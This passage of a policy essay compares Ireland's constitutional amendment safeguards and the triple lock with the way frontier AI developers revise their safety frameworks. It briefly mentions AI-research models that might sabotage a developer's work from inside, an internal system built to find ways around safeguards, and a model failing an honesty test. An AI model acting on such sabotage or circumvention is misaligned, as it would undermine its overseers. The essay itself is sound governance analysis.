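De Valera's government moved to abolish the Seanad in 1934, even though people understood it to be among the guarantees the state had given the Protestant, pro-British minority in the south in 1922. The Seanad could only delay the bill, and it ceased to exist in 1936. Under the old Article 47, three fifths of the senators could have forced a referendum on the abolition, but parliament had removed that power in 1928 during an unrelated dispute.

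With the Seanad gone, the Dáil could amend the constitution by itself. When Edward VIII abdicated in December 1936, de Valera used the crisis to remove the Crown and its representative, the Governor-General, from the constitution. He did this through ordinary legislation that took effect on 11 December (Hogan 2024, *The Supreme Court and the Winter of 1936-37*). By the end of that year, the Oireachtas had passed 25 Acts amending the constitution and put none of them to a referendum. According to History Ireland, only 31 of the 72 original articles were still intact.

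These changes also weakened the courts. Article 65 allowed judges to strike down laws that conflicted with the constitution, but parliament could answer any such ruling by changing the constitution. A speaker quoted in the record of the Oireachtas (1924) had heard that members of the former Court of Appeal wanted to go further and have the Attorney General argue that the constitution was an ordinary statute that could be amended like any other. The Attorney General refused. If the argument had succeeded, an Act that conflicted with the constitution might have amended it implicitly.

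How much harm this did is debatable. Hickey points out that most of the later changes were meant to end Ireland's subordination to the British Crown, and voters might well have approved many of them. He also discusses the legal scholar Gerard Quinn's comparison with Germany, where the Nazis used formally lawful methods to dismantle the Weimar constitution in the same years. Quinn's point is that legal protection was similarly weak in both countries, and the results were very different because the people in power wanted different things. Article 2A is the clearest evidence that even a democratic government might want to do something drastic.

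### The repair of 1937

During the debate on abolishing the Seanad, de Valera said he favoured protecting fundamental rights from amendment except by referendum or a special majority in the Dáil. His government later drafted a new constitution, which parliament approved and voters accepted on 1 July 1937 by 685,105 votes to 526,945.

That was 56.5 per cent of the valid votes and 38.6 per cent of the register. This result would have failed the referendum test in Article 50, which required two thirds of the votes or half the register. If that test had ever applied, it could have blocked the constitution that gave Irish voters a lasting veto.

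The new constitution also let parliament amend it without a referendum at first. Article 51 gave parliament this power for three years after the first President took office, but did not let it amend Article 46, which requires a referendum, or Article 51 itself. The *Ryan* majority had found nothing in the old Article 50 to stop parliament from rewriting that article, and the drafters of 1937 added the missing prohibition. They also allowed the President to insist on a referendum during those three years if an amendment was important enough, which partly replaced the check that parliament had abolished in 1928.

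The protection had a gap because Article 51 did not exclude Article 47 of the new constitution, which requires only a majority of the votes cast. In principle, parliament could have changed the required majority during those three years, although it could not have abolished the vote.

A high threshold gives no protection if the body it is meant to bind can postpone or rewrite it first. No referendum was ever held under the 1922 constitution, which required a two-thirds majority, whereas voters have rejected 13 amendments under the 1937 constitution, which requires only a bare majority. A frontier developer would repeat the mistake of 1922 if it promised that changes to its safety framework would need outside approval from some future date, but let its board change the date. Some company charters avoid this by protecting their own voting rules.

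Parliament used the three-year power twice. On 2 September 1939, the day after Germany invaded Poland, it widened the constitution's definition of "time of war" to cover conflicts Ireland was not taking part in. This let the government use emergency powers while the country stayed neutral.

The second amendment was a long list of changes. The Oireachtas' *Second Amendment of the Constitution Bill, 1940* (1940) begins by replacing a single Irish word in Article 11 and leaving the English text alone, the kind of correction the drafters of 1922 had in mind. Other changes were more substantial, including a bar on challenging a law in court if the Supreme Court had already approved it at the President's request. In April 1941 the chair of the Dáil refused to let members add more sweeping proposals, giving the abolition of the referendum as an example of a change too remote from the bill (Oireachtas,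 1941).

The bill became law on 30 May 1941, according to the Irish Statute Book's *Second Amendment of the Constitution Act, 1941* (1941). The first President had taken office on 25 June 1938, so parliament had less than four weeks left in which it could amend the constitution without a referendum. This time it could not vote itself an extension, and the power lapsed on schedule.

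## What the Irish rule does not protect

The referendum requirement in Articles 46 and 47 protects only the wording of the Irish Constitution. Judges decide what the words mean, the Oireachtas decides whether to pass the laws needed to put some of them into effect, and governments decide which promises to offer voters as constitutional text. These decisions affect how much the Constitution restrains a government, and a company's safety framework can have the same gaps.

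### Rights that judges found in Article 40.3

In the early 1960s Gladys Ryan, a Dublin mother, went to court to stop the authorities from adding fluoride to the public water supply. The Constitution doesn't mention drinking water. Article 40.3 guarantees "the personal rights of the citizen" and requires the State to protect "in particular" the citizen's life, person, good name and property rights. In the High Court, Mr Justice Kenny took "in particular" to mean that the general guarantee covered more than those four, and he held that bodily integrity was one of the unlisted rights.

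Ryan lost because the judge found, after a 65-day hearing, that fluoride in the planned concentration was harmless. But the Supreme Court accepted the judge's reading of Article 40.3, and *Ryan v Attorney General* (1965) became the basis for a series of "unenumerated" rights, which the text does not list. Over the next two decades judges recognised rights to go to court, to earn a living and to travel abroad.

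The best-known case is *McGee v Attorney General* (1973). Customs officers had seized contraceptives ordered by Mary McGee, a married woman for whom another pregnancy would have been dangerous. The Supreme Court struck down the ban on importing them by four to one, and most of the majority relied on a right to marital privacy under Article 40.3. The Oireachtas could have repealed the ban at any time, but after the ruling it could not restore the ban without a referendum, although no referendum had created the right.

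The amendment rule therefore protects a court's interpretation as well as the text. A few judges can adopt a new reading, but only a referendum or a later court decision can reverse it. This mattered in abortion law. Campaigners feared that the courts would extend *McGee* to abortion, and in 1983 voters approved the Eighth Amendment, which protected the right to life of the unborn "with due regard to the equal right ...". In 1992 the Supreme Court held in *Attorney General v X*, a case about a suicidal 14-year-old who had become pregnant through rape, that these words permitted an abortion where the mother's life was at real and substantial risk, including from suicide. Governments asked voters to exclude the risk of suicide in 1992 and again in 2002. Voters refused both times, so the court's reading stood until they repealed the amendment in 2018.

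Whether this is a defect depends on who interprets the text. The ruler Regina got around her limit by deciding for herself what counted as a law about religion. In *Ryan* and *McGee*, judges whom the government could not dismiss at will interpreted the text in a way that restricted the government further. That kind of interpretation is less worrying for someone who wants a text to restrain those in power, though voters may still object that they were not consulted.

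Judges can also interpret a constitutional limit loosely. Article 40.4 prohibits depriving a citizen of liberty "save in accordance with law". In December 1939 the High Court ruled against the government's power to intern people without trial. Parliament passed a new internment bill, and in 1940 the Supreme Court upheld it, taking "law" to mean whatever law was in force. On that reading the clause gave almost no protection against parliament. Later judges required the law to meet standards of basic fairness, although the wording of the clause had not changed.

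The courts have since become more careful about finding new rights. Some judges had traced unenumerated rights to natural law, but in 1995 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that natural law could override the Constitution. In *TD v Minister for Education* (2001), a case about secure accommodation for troubled children, Chief Justice Keane had grave doubts that courts should ever declare social and economic rights to be unenumerated rights.

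The campaign group Friends of the Irish Environment asked the Supreme Court in 2020 to recognise a right to a healthy environment. The group won because the government's climate plan was too vague to satisfy the statute that required it, but the court declined to recognise the right, which Chief Justice Clarke found too ill-defined. He also preferred to speak of "derived" rights, since a judge should be able to show that a right has some root in the text or structure of the Constitution. This restriction is sensible, but the judges imposed it on themselves and their successors could relax it.

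### A vote that parliament left unused for four decades

Six of the 60 members of the Seanad represent university graduates. The 1937 Constitution gave three seats to the National University of Ireland and three to the University of Dublin (Trinity College). In 1979 the government was planning to break up the National University, and it proposed a Seventh Amendment to let the Oireachtas reallocate the seats and include other institutions of higher education. On 5 July about 92 per cent of those who voted approved it, on a turnout of under 29 per cent.

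The break-up never happened, and governments lost their immediate reason to act. New universities opened, including Limerick and Dublin City University in 1989, but their graduates had no vote for these seats. Article 46 did not help them, because voters had already approved the change and successive governments did not carry it out.

Tomás Heneghan, a graduate of the University of Limerick, eventually sued. The State argued that the amendment, which said provision "may be made by law" for the wider electorate, gave the Oireachtas a power it was free not to use. The High Court agreed. On 31 March 2023, however, a majority of the Supreme Court held in *Heneghan v Minister for Housing, Planning and Local Government* that the Oireachtas could not keep restricting the vote to graduates of the two original universities.

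The court declared the relevant parts of the 1937 election law unconstitutional. Striking them down at once would have left no valid law for filling the six seats, so it suspended its declaration, first until the end of July 2023 and later until 31 May 2025. The Oireachtas responded in 2024 with an Act merging the two constituencies into one six-seat constituency and extending the vote to graduates of other Irish institutions. The Seanad election of January 2025 still used the old electorate, so the next general election to the Seanad will be the first under the new rules.

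The case is mildly encouraging about enforcement, since one citizen again brought a constitutional claim and won. But it took almost 44 years, and the court could only remove the old law and set a deadline, leaving parliament to write the new one. The drafting made matters worse, because "shall" would have given the State much less to argue about. *Beware of ‘wishful thinking’ in referendum wordings, says judge* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes a judge's general remark that in a referendum "the words really do matter a great deal".

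### The triple lock and the common defence ban

After Irish voters rejected the Treaty of Nice in 2001, partly because of worries about military neutrality, the government offered two assurances before asking them again. It put one in the Constitution. The amendment that voters approved in October 2002 allowed Ireland to ratify the treaty and barred the State from joining an EU common defence. Voters kept the ban when they approved the Treaty of Lisbon in 2009. A government would have to win a referendum to remove it.

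The other assurance concerned the "triple lock", the rule that Ireland may send more than 12 troops to an international force only with a United Nations (UN) mandate, a government decision and the approval of the Dáil. At an EU summit in Seville in June 2002, the government issued a National Declaration that restated these conditions. In it, the government also promised a referendum before Ireland joined a common defence or adopted any treaty that departed from military neutrality. It did not promise a referendum on changing the lock itself, which the declaration described as a requirement "in accordance with Irish law".

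That law is ordinary statute. The opinion article *Local authorities won't follow party line on the triple lock*, in the Irish Examiner, argues that governments introduced the lock to persuade people to vote for the Nice and Lisbon treaties, though the statutory conditions go back to 1960 and the declaration gave them a new political role. The Oireachtas had also loosened them before. In 2003 Ireland stayed out of an EU peacekeeping mission in Macedonia because the mission lacked the kind of UN authorisation Irish law then required. In 2006 the Oireachtas changed the definition, without needing a referendum, so that a UN resolution merely endorsing or supporting a force would be enough.

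The government now wants to remove the UN condition. The Oireachtas' *Defence (Amendment) Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) sets out the changes, which also affect the Dáil's role.

| Condition for joining an international force | Current law | Bill as published in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN mandate | Required, from the Security Council or the General Assembly | Not required, but the force must act consistently with the UN Charter and international law |
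| Government decision | Required | Required |
| Dáil approval | Required for more than 12 troops | Required for more than 50 troops |

The bill would allow Irish troops to join missions led by the EU or other regional organisations for peacekeeping, peace enforcement or conflict prevention. It also contains rules on suspending members of the Defence Forces who face serious criminal charges. Article 46 would prohibit that combination in a bill to amend the Constitution.

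### The arguments over the UN mandate

The government's main complaint is that any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a mission. In a speech to the Seanad in January, the defence minister called their power over Irish deployments "not acceptable" (gov.ie, 2026). In March the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, told the Dáil that the council was "paralysed" and that Ireland's future in peacekeeping was at risk, according to Socialist Voice's *The Defence (Amendment) Bill 2025 and What It Means for Irish Neutrality*, which opposes the bill. A veto can have little to do with a mission's merits. China blocked the renewal of a UN force in Macedonia in 1999, shortly after Macedonia had recognised Taiwan.

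Ministers also argue that the bill leaves neutrality alone. The Irish Times' *‘It ain’t changing’* (2026) reports that Simon Harris, the Tánaiste (deputy prime minister), held up a copy of the Constitution during a Dáil debate in November and said that it meant the State "can't join common defences". Harris was defending the bill with an assurance that an earlier government had put into the Constitution, but the bill would weaken a different assurance, which that government had left out. The constitutional ban is also narrower than his remark suggests, since it covers an EU common defence and does not mention neutrality or NATO.

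Opponents of removing the lock think it prevents deployments that the ban does not. Paul Murphy, a left-wing member of the Dáil, said that it stops governments from sending troops "wherever they want or wherever the US or Nato asks them to". The Irish Neutrality League, a campaign group, warns in *3 Weeks to Save the Triple Lock!* that "peace enforcement" could become a cover for war. According to a summary by the Oireachtas (2025), the parliamentary committee that examined an earlier draft made 27 recommendations, including safeguards in case the lock changed, but did not explicitly recommend removing it.

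The opponents have a good structural argument, because the government normally controls a majority in the Dáil, so the UN mandate is the only one of the three conditions that depends on outside consent. Helen McEntee, the minister for foreign affairs and defence, promises "meaningful democratic oversight" in The Journal's *Government pushes ahead with steps to scrap the Triple Lock*, but this would come mainly from the government's own majority, and only for contingents of more than 50.

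The government is also right that the value of a veto depends on who holds it. Irish voters have a stake in where Irish troops go, but a permanent member of the Security Council may block a mission for its own reasons. This is a stronger argument for changing the UN condition than for abolishing it. Current law also accepts a mandate from the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, although the assembly has very rarely authorised peacekeeping forces. *Let the people decide* (Finnerty, 2026) reports that Barry Heneghan, an independent who supports the government (and is not the Heneghan of the Seanad case), has suggested passing emergency legislation when a veto blocks a particular mission. He also wants a referendum on the lock, because it was part of the debate before the Nice vote of 2002.

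### The attempt to force a referendum

On 21 October 2026 the bill passed its second stage, the Dáil's vote on its general principles, by 79 votes to 71 (Burne, 2026, *Dáil votes to abolish the Triple Lock by 79 votes to 71*). Opponents then looked for a way to trigger a referendum, but one plan failed on a technicality, as The Irish Times reported on 8 November in *Clever plan to trigger a referendum on the triple lock trips up* (2026).

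The Constitution makes it hard for opponents of an ordinary bill to force a referendum on it. Under Article 27, a petition for an ordinary referendum needs the support of a majority of senators and a third of the Dáil. The 71 members who voted against the triple lock bill are well over a third of the Dáil's 174, but they would also need a majority of the Seanad, where the Taoiseach appoints 11 of the 60 members and the government usually wins votes. If the Seanad passes the bill, the procedure is not available.

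The President cannot call a referendum herself either. Catherine Connolly attended an event supporting the triple lock in 2025, before she was elected President, but if she dislikes a bill, she must either sign it or refer it to the Supreme Court. The court would then decide whether the bill conflicts with the Constitution, which does not contain the triple lock.

This left the bill's critics to bargain inside the Dáil. Willie O'Dea, a former defence minister from the Taoiseach's party, Fianna Fáil, proposed requiring the approval of the General Assembly but not the Security Council, according to Loughlin (2026), in *Foreign affairs minister to consider amendment to triple lock legislation*. That would have kept the need for outside consent but removed the veto. Such a rule is meant to constrain the government, but McEntee said the next day that she would not accept a change that "ties our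 hands", according to The Irish Times' *Triple lock Bill won’t change in a way that ‘ties our hands’* (2026).

The bill had not become law by early December. On 3 December O'Dea said he would support it after all because promised amendments had "reassured" him (The Irish Times, *O’Dea confirms he will support Government’s plan to overhaul triple lock*, 2026). McNally's *12 Fianna Fáil TDs to back triple lock bill* (2026) reported the same day that a dozen of the party's members in the Dáil would vote for it. With their votes, the government can expect to pass the bill without consulting the electorate that received the assurance in 2002.

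## How developers change their safety frameworks now

The Irish government needs a majority in the Dáil to remove the triple lock's UN condition, and opponents have had months to argue against its bill. A frontier developer's board or managers can weaken its safety framework on their own, and the public may learn of the change on the day it takes effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can all do this without outside permission, though they differ in how much they record and explain their changes.

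### Who decides

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board but has no vote on the policy. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the date it takes effect and record the differences from the old text in a change log.

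Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, then the company's leadership decides. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind promises to review the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. Google DeepMind carries out the review and decides what to change.

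These amendment rules have no special protection against being amended themselves. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised to publish a new text "before any changes take effect". Version 3.0 replaced this with the present wording, which lets Anthropic publish a change and apply it on the same day. Anthropic made this change through its ordinary procedure, because no stricter one applied. In Ireland, a referendum must take place at least 30 days after the government fixes its date.

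One part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) a veto. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead with them. If a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar dangers, both the board and the LTBT must approve the report. But the board could delete that requirement without the LTBT's approval, as long as it consulted the LTBT first. The Oireachtas used a similar gap when it repealed the voters' check in 1928.

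Enforcement is also mostly internal. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so the people who propose changes to the policy also interpret it. Employees can report breaches anonymously, and a report about the officer must be able to reach a board member. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures, but the policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could report a skipped step but has no mandate to find that a model was too dangerous to release.

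California's Senate Bill 53 adds less than it might. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner document to satisfy the law. The more detailed commitments in its RSP remain voluntary.

### Nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic put nine versions of the RSP into effect between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in less than five months.

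| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | New capability thresholds; more flexible rules on testing and safeguards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Revised research threshold; statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
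| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power for the LTBT over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Research threshold revised again; fewer employees guaranteed an unredacted Risk Report |

Some of these revisions made the policy stricter. Version 3.0 required Anthropic only to consult the LTBT when choosing outside reviewers for a Risk Report. Version 3.2 requires the LTBT's approval and also lets it demand a review. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to say so when it removes material from a public report. But that version also reduced employee access to the unredacted report, which Anthropic must now show to at least 200 employees instead of everyone with regular clearance.

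Version 2.0 followed a review of Anthropic's first year under the RSP. On its page of updates, the company reported a small number of instances in which it had not met the letter of the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The new version extended the interval to six months because, Anthropic said, rushed testing had produced worse tests. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold "scaling buffer" the policy required, a safety margin between the models it tested and dangerous ones. The new version dropped the figure because the company's methods could not support such precise predictions.

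Both explanations are plausible, and outsiders might never have noticed the shortfalls if Anthropic hadn't disclosed them. Even so, the company dealt with two breaches of its rules partly by relaxing them. Ireland, by contrast, obeyed the triple lock in 2003 and relaxed it only later.

### The security standard of May 2025

Version 2.2 is the clearest case of a company changing a commitment just as it was about to apply. At the time, the RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These safeguards included a security standard meant to prevent theft of the model's weights. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3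 for the first time.

The change was in a footnote about insiders. The security standard had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic still had to guard against theft by employees without such access.

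In the change log, Anthropic argued that the dangers in question did not warrant protection against these insiders. The weapons scenario involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak, which reliably defeats a model's safeguards, is more likely than theft to lead to that. The policy also required ASL-3 security for models able to do the work of a junior AI researcher, but the company's main worry about those models was that they might sabotage its work from inside, which requires no theft.

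This reasoning makes sense for the weapons scenario, at least in the short run. It is weaker for research, because a less careful company or a hostile state could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI development. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the standard, which still required strong protection against organised cybercrime groups and corporate espionage teams. Hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account, which would give them the same access as that employee.

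Anthropic describes version 2.2 on its website as "a minor revision". Whether it was minor depends on how many people have the relevant access. In the change log, Anthropic refers to a "relatively small number" of employees who might be capable of theft, but gives no figure. Much of the ordinary engineering at an AI company may involve systems that process model weights.

The timing matters because, if Anthropic failed to meet the standard, version 2.2 required interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those were not enough, Anthropic had to withdraw the model or, for a security failure, delete its weights. Anthropic may already have met the older, broader standard, in which case the release did not depend on the edit. It may instead have relied on interim measures for a few days, or it may have needed the edit to comply. Anthropic published the new text, a marked-up copy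 and an explanation of the threat scenarios, but did not explain in them why it made the change when it did.

A developer can weaken a safety requirement late in good faith, because it learns more about a model's dangers as it finishes testing and may rightly conclude that the requirement was excessive. Outsiders, however, can't easily distinguish this from a company weakening a requirement it was about to miss. If Anthropic had published its proposal a month in advance, other security experts would have had time to question it before the company relied on it.

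### The pause commitment and version 3.0

In version 2.2, Anthropic described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. It expressly promised to pause training only if a new model was at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and the company had not put that security in place. By February 2026, Anthropic had already activated ASL-3. It had promised to specify the safeguards for more dangerous models before training or deploying those models, but most of these safeguards were still unspecified. The general promise implied a commitment to pause at these later thresholds, but the policy did not state it explicitly.

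Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the general promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it puts the demanding standards in the second group. For AI that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even the most capable states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep and analyse detailed records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish the results. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

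The new version still commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, and Anthropic must delay until it at least matches them. Neither commitment applies if several companies have similarly capable models and one of them lacks strong safety measures. Anthropic decides which situation it is in, and concedes that it will often lack the information to know.

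Earlier versions also let Anthropic loosen its commitments, under conditions that became easier to meet over time. The first RSP, in 2023, allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. A footnote in version 2.2 said that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

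In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy through its ordinary amendment procedure, which sets no conditions, instead of relying on that footnote. Version 3.0 justifies the rewrite by describing a world in which careful developers pause and careless ones set the pace, but adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". The footnote's limits offered little protection because the board could replace the whole policy without showing that any of them had been met.

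Anthropic gave its reasons openly. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the release, concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself "to the mast", and adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky said the old framework put great pressure on the company to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not believe it had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

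Anthropic kept much of its internal oversight in the rewrite, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, the reporting channel for staff, the annual procedural review and the rule against contracts that stop employees from raising safety concerns. It also promised to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they were. The new text omits two smaller commitments, one to notify the US government when a model needed more than the basic safeguards and one to rehearse emergencies, including a pause in training.

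The main additions are disclosure requirements. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals that it describes as public targets and "not hard commitments". Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to properly judge its conclusions.

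In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI policy research organisation GovAI values the transparency that Anthropic's rewrite adds, although most of it still depends on the company's own reporting. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow, but it worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken theirs. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* is more critical and describes the rewrite as part of a trend of companies weakening their commitments as profit incentives grow. A commitment that a company would break under pressure gave little protection, but employees and critics could at least hold the company to it while it was in place.

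In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that month by its chief executive, Amodei (2026), includes a section on the company's "voluntary actions". The pause is good evidence that Anthropic can be willing to accept the disadvantages of pausing without a fixed promise. But it doesn't replace the promise, because the company can choose when to end a voluntary pause.

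### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the conduct of rivals

OpenAI had already allowed for competition in its April 2025 framework, which lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

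The last condition sets a minimum level of safeguards, which the footnote in Anthropic's version 2.2 did not. But that minimum depends on the rival's safeguards, so if the rival has almost none, OpenAI could keep its promise with very weak ones. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met all the conditions. By contrast, an Irish government that wanted to skip a referendum because other countries had ratified a treaty would have to defend its reasoning in court.

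A company may not need such a clause if it can interpret its framework in its own favor. Gallagher describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that classification should have triggered the framework's safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals that its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

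Nobody had the authority to settle the question before the release, whereas the Irish Supreme Court ruled on Mark McCrystal's complaint before the vote.

Google DeepMind's framework became more detailed over its first three versions, but also more dependent on other companies. The first, in May 2024, covered dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If a model came close to a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company said it would put deployment or development on hold, or take further precautions such as more precise testing. In the second version, in February 2025, the company recommended a security level for each threshold and added a procedure for reviewing safeguards before deployment. It also presented the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. The third, in September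 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some models used only inside the company.

A framework can grow longer and cover more dangers while its central promise becomes weaker. Counting the added thresholds and procedures would therefore mislead readers about how much the framework restrains the company.

Google has also faced a dispute over how to interpret its framework. According to Gallagher, the framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further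 safety evaluations. A week afterwards Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher took this as a sign that the update had been running on a new model all along.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally when models approached danger thresholds. Some of the companies cited their competitors' actions. Anthropic still received the best grade for its safety framework, a B minus. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers gave the grades, largely on the basis of public documents. It also notes that the institute campaigns for strong action against AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. This calls for some caution about the grades, but less about the retreat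 from pausing, which anyone can check by comparing versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP.

### How quiet the revisions have been

Critics often accuse AI companies of revising their promises quietly. This could mean that a company changes its published text without telling anyone, records the change in a log that few people read, or announces a rewrite prominently but explains how it weakens the commitments less clearly than how it strengthens them.

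There is little evidence that developers edit their frameworks without announcing it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them. Gallagher draws on that work to sort recent cases into evading, ignoring and changing the rules. The example of changing the rules is version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which the company announced. Most of the other cases concern what companies did while the text stayed the same, as when xAI released a model that failed the honesty test in its own week-old framework. Gallagher gives no count of unannounced edits. Someone has to save old copies to catch one, so there could be more than have been documented.

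Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) eight times and keeps every earlier version online. It also offers marked-up copies of versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report. Readers can find out what changed by comparing the texts, which a duty only to give notice of changes would not guarantee.

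The summaries are less reliable than the texts. Under the heading "Iterative Commitment" in the change log for version 2.1, Anthropic first makes a new promise to reconsider all the capability thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. It then discloses that it has dropped an older promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. On its website, Anthropic mentions only the new promise and describes the revision as "minor updates". Less than eight weeks later the company activated ASL-3, at which point the older promise would have required it to have tests for ASL-4.

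Version 3.0 changed the most of any revision but has the shortest entry in the change log, with two sentences that describe the update as a comprehensive rewrite and refer readers to the announcement. There, Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and to increase "transparency and accountability". The website offers no marked-up copy, which is understandable because almost every line would be marked. But the change log also omits smaller losses, such as the end of the promise to publish changes before they take effect.

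At least one later edit is also hard to find, because none of the change log's entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 describes it. Version 3.0 required Risk Reports to cover a model used only inside the company if it posed significant risks beyond those of the public models, including risks from chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 requires this only for risks from misalignment and automated research. The narrower rule may be sensible, because outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach, though they might steal it. The closest entry in the change log, for version 3.3, mentions a refined approach to "off-cycle updates", the extra reports Anthropic publishes between Risk Reports.

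OpenAI's list of changes in April 2025 had a similar omission. Adler pointed out at the time that OpenAI had not listed the end of a general requirement to test its fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose.

These omissions matter for the weak form of the question, because in each case the company loosened a commitment without clearly saying so.

A company can choose to keep a better record. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and target date of each safety goal that the company has completed or meaningfully modified. One such goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The entry records that Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, and removed it from the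 Roadmap on 19 October.

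## Locks inside the company

A good change log helps outsiders notice that a company has weakened a commitment, but it doesn't let anyone block the change. Company law can give someone that power. Founders already use it to entrench their own control. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. These structures usually leave most of the votes with a small group, however many shares the public buys. A company could use the same tools to entrench a safety commitment.

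### Policy, bylaw and charter

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and so is OpenAI's operating company. Under Delaware's General Corporation Law, a company can put a rule in a policy, a bylaw or its charter, and the choice determines who can change the rule.

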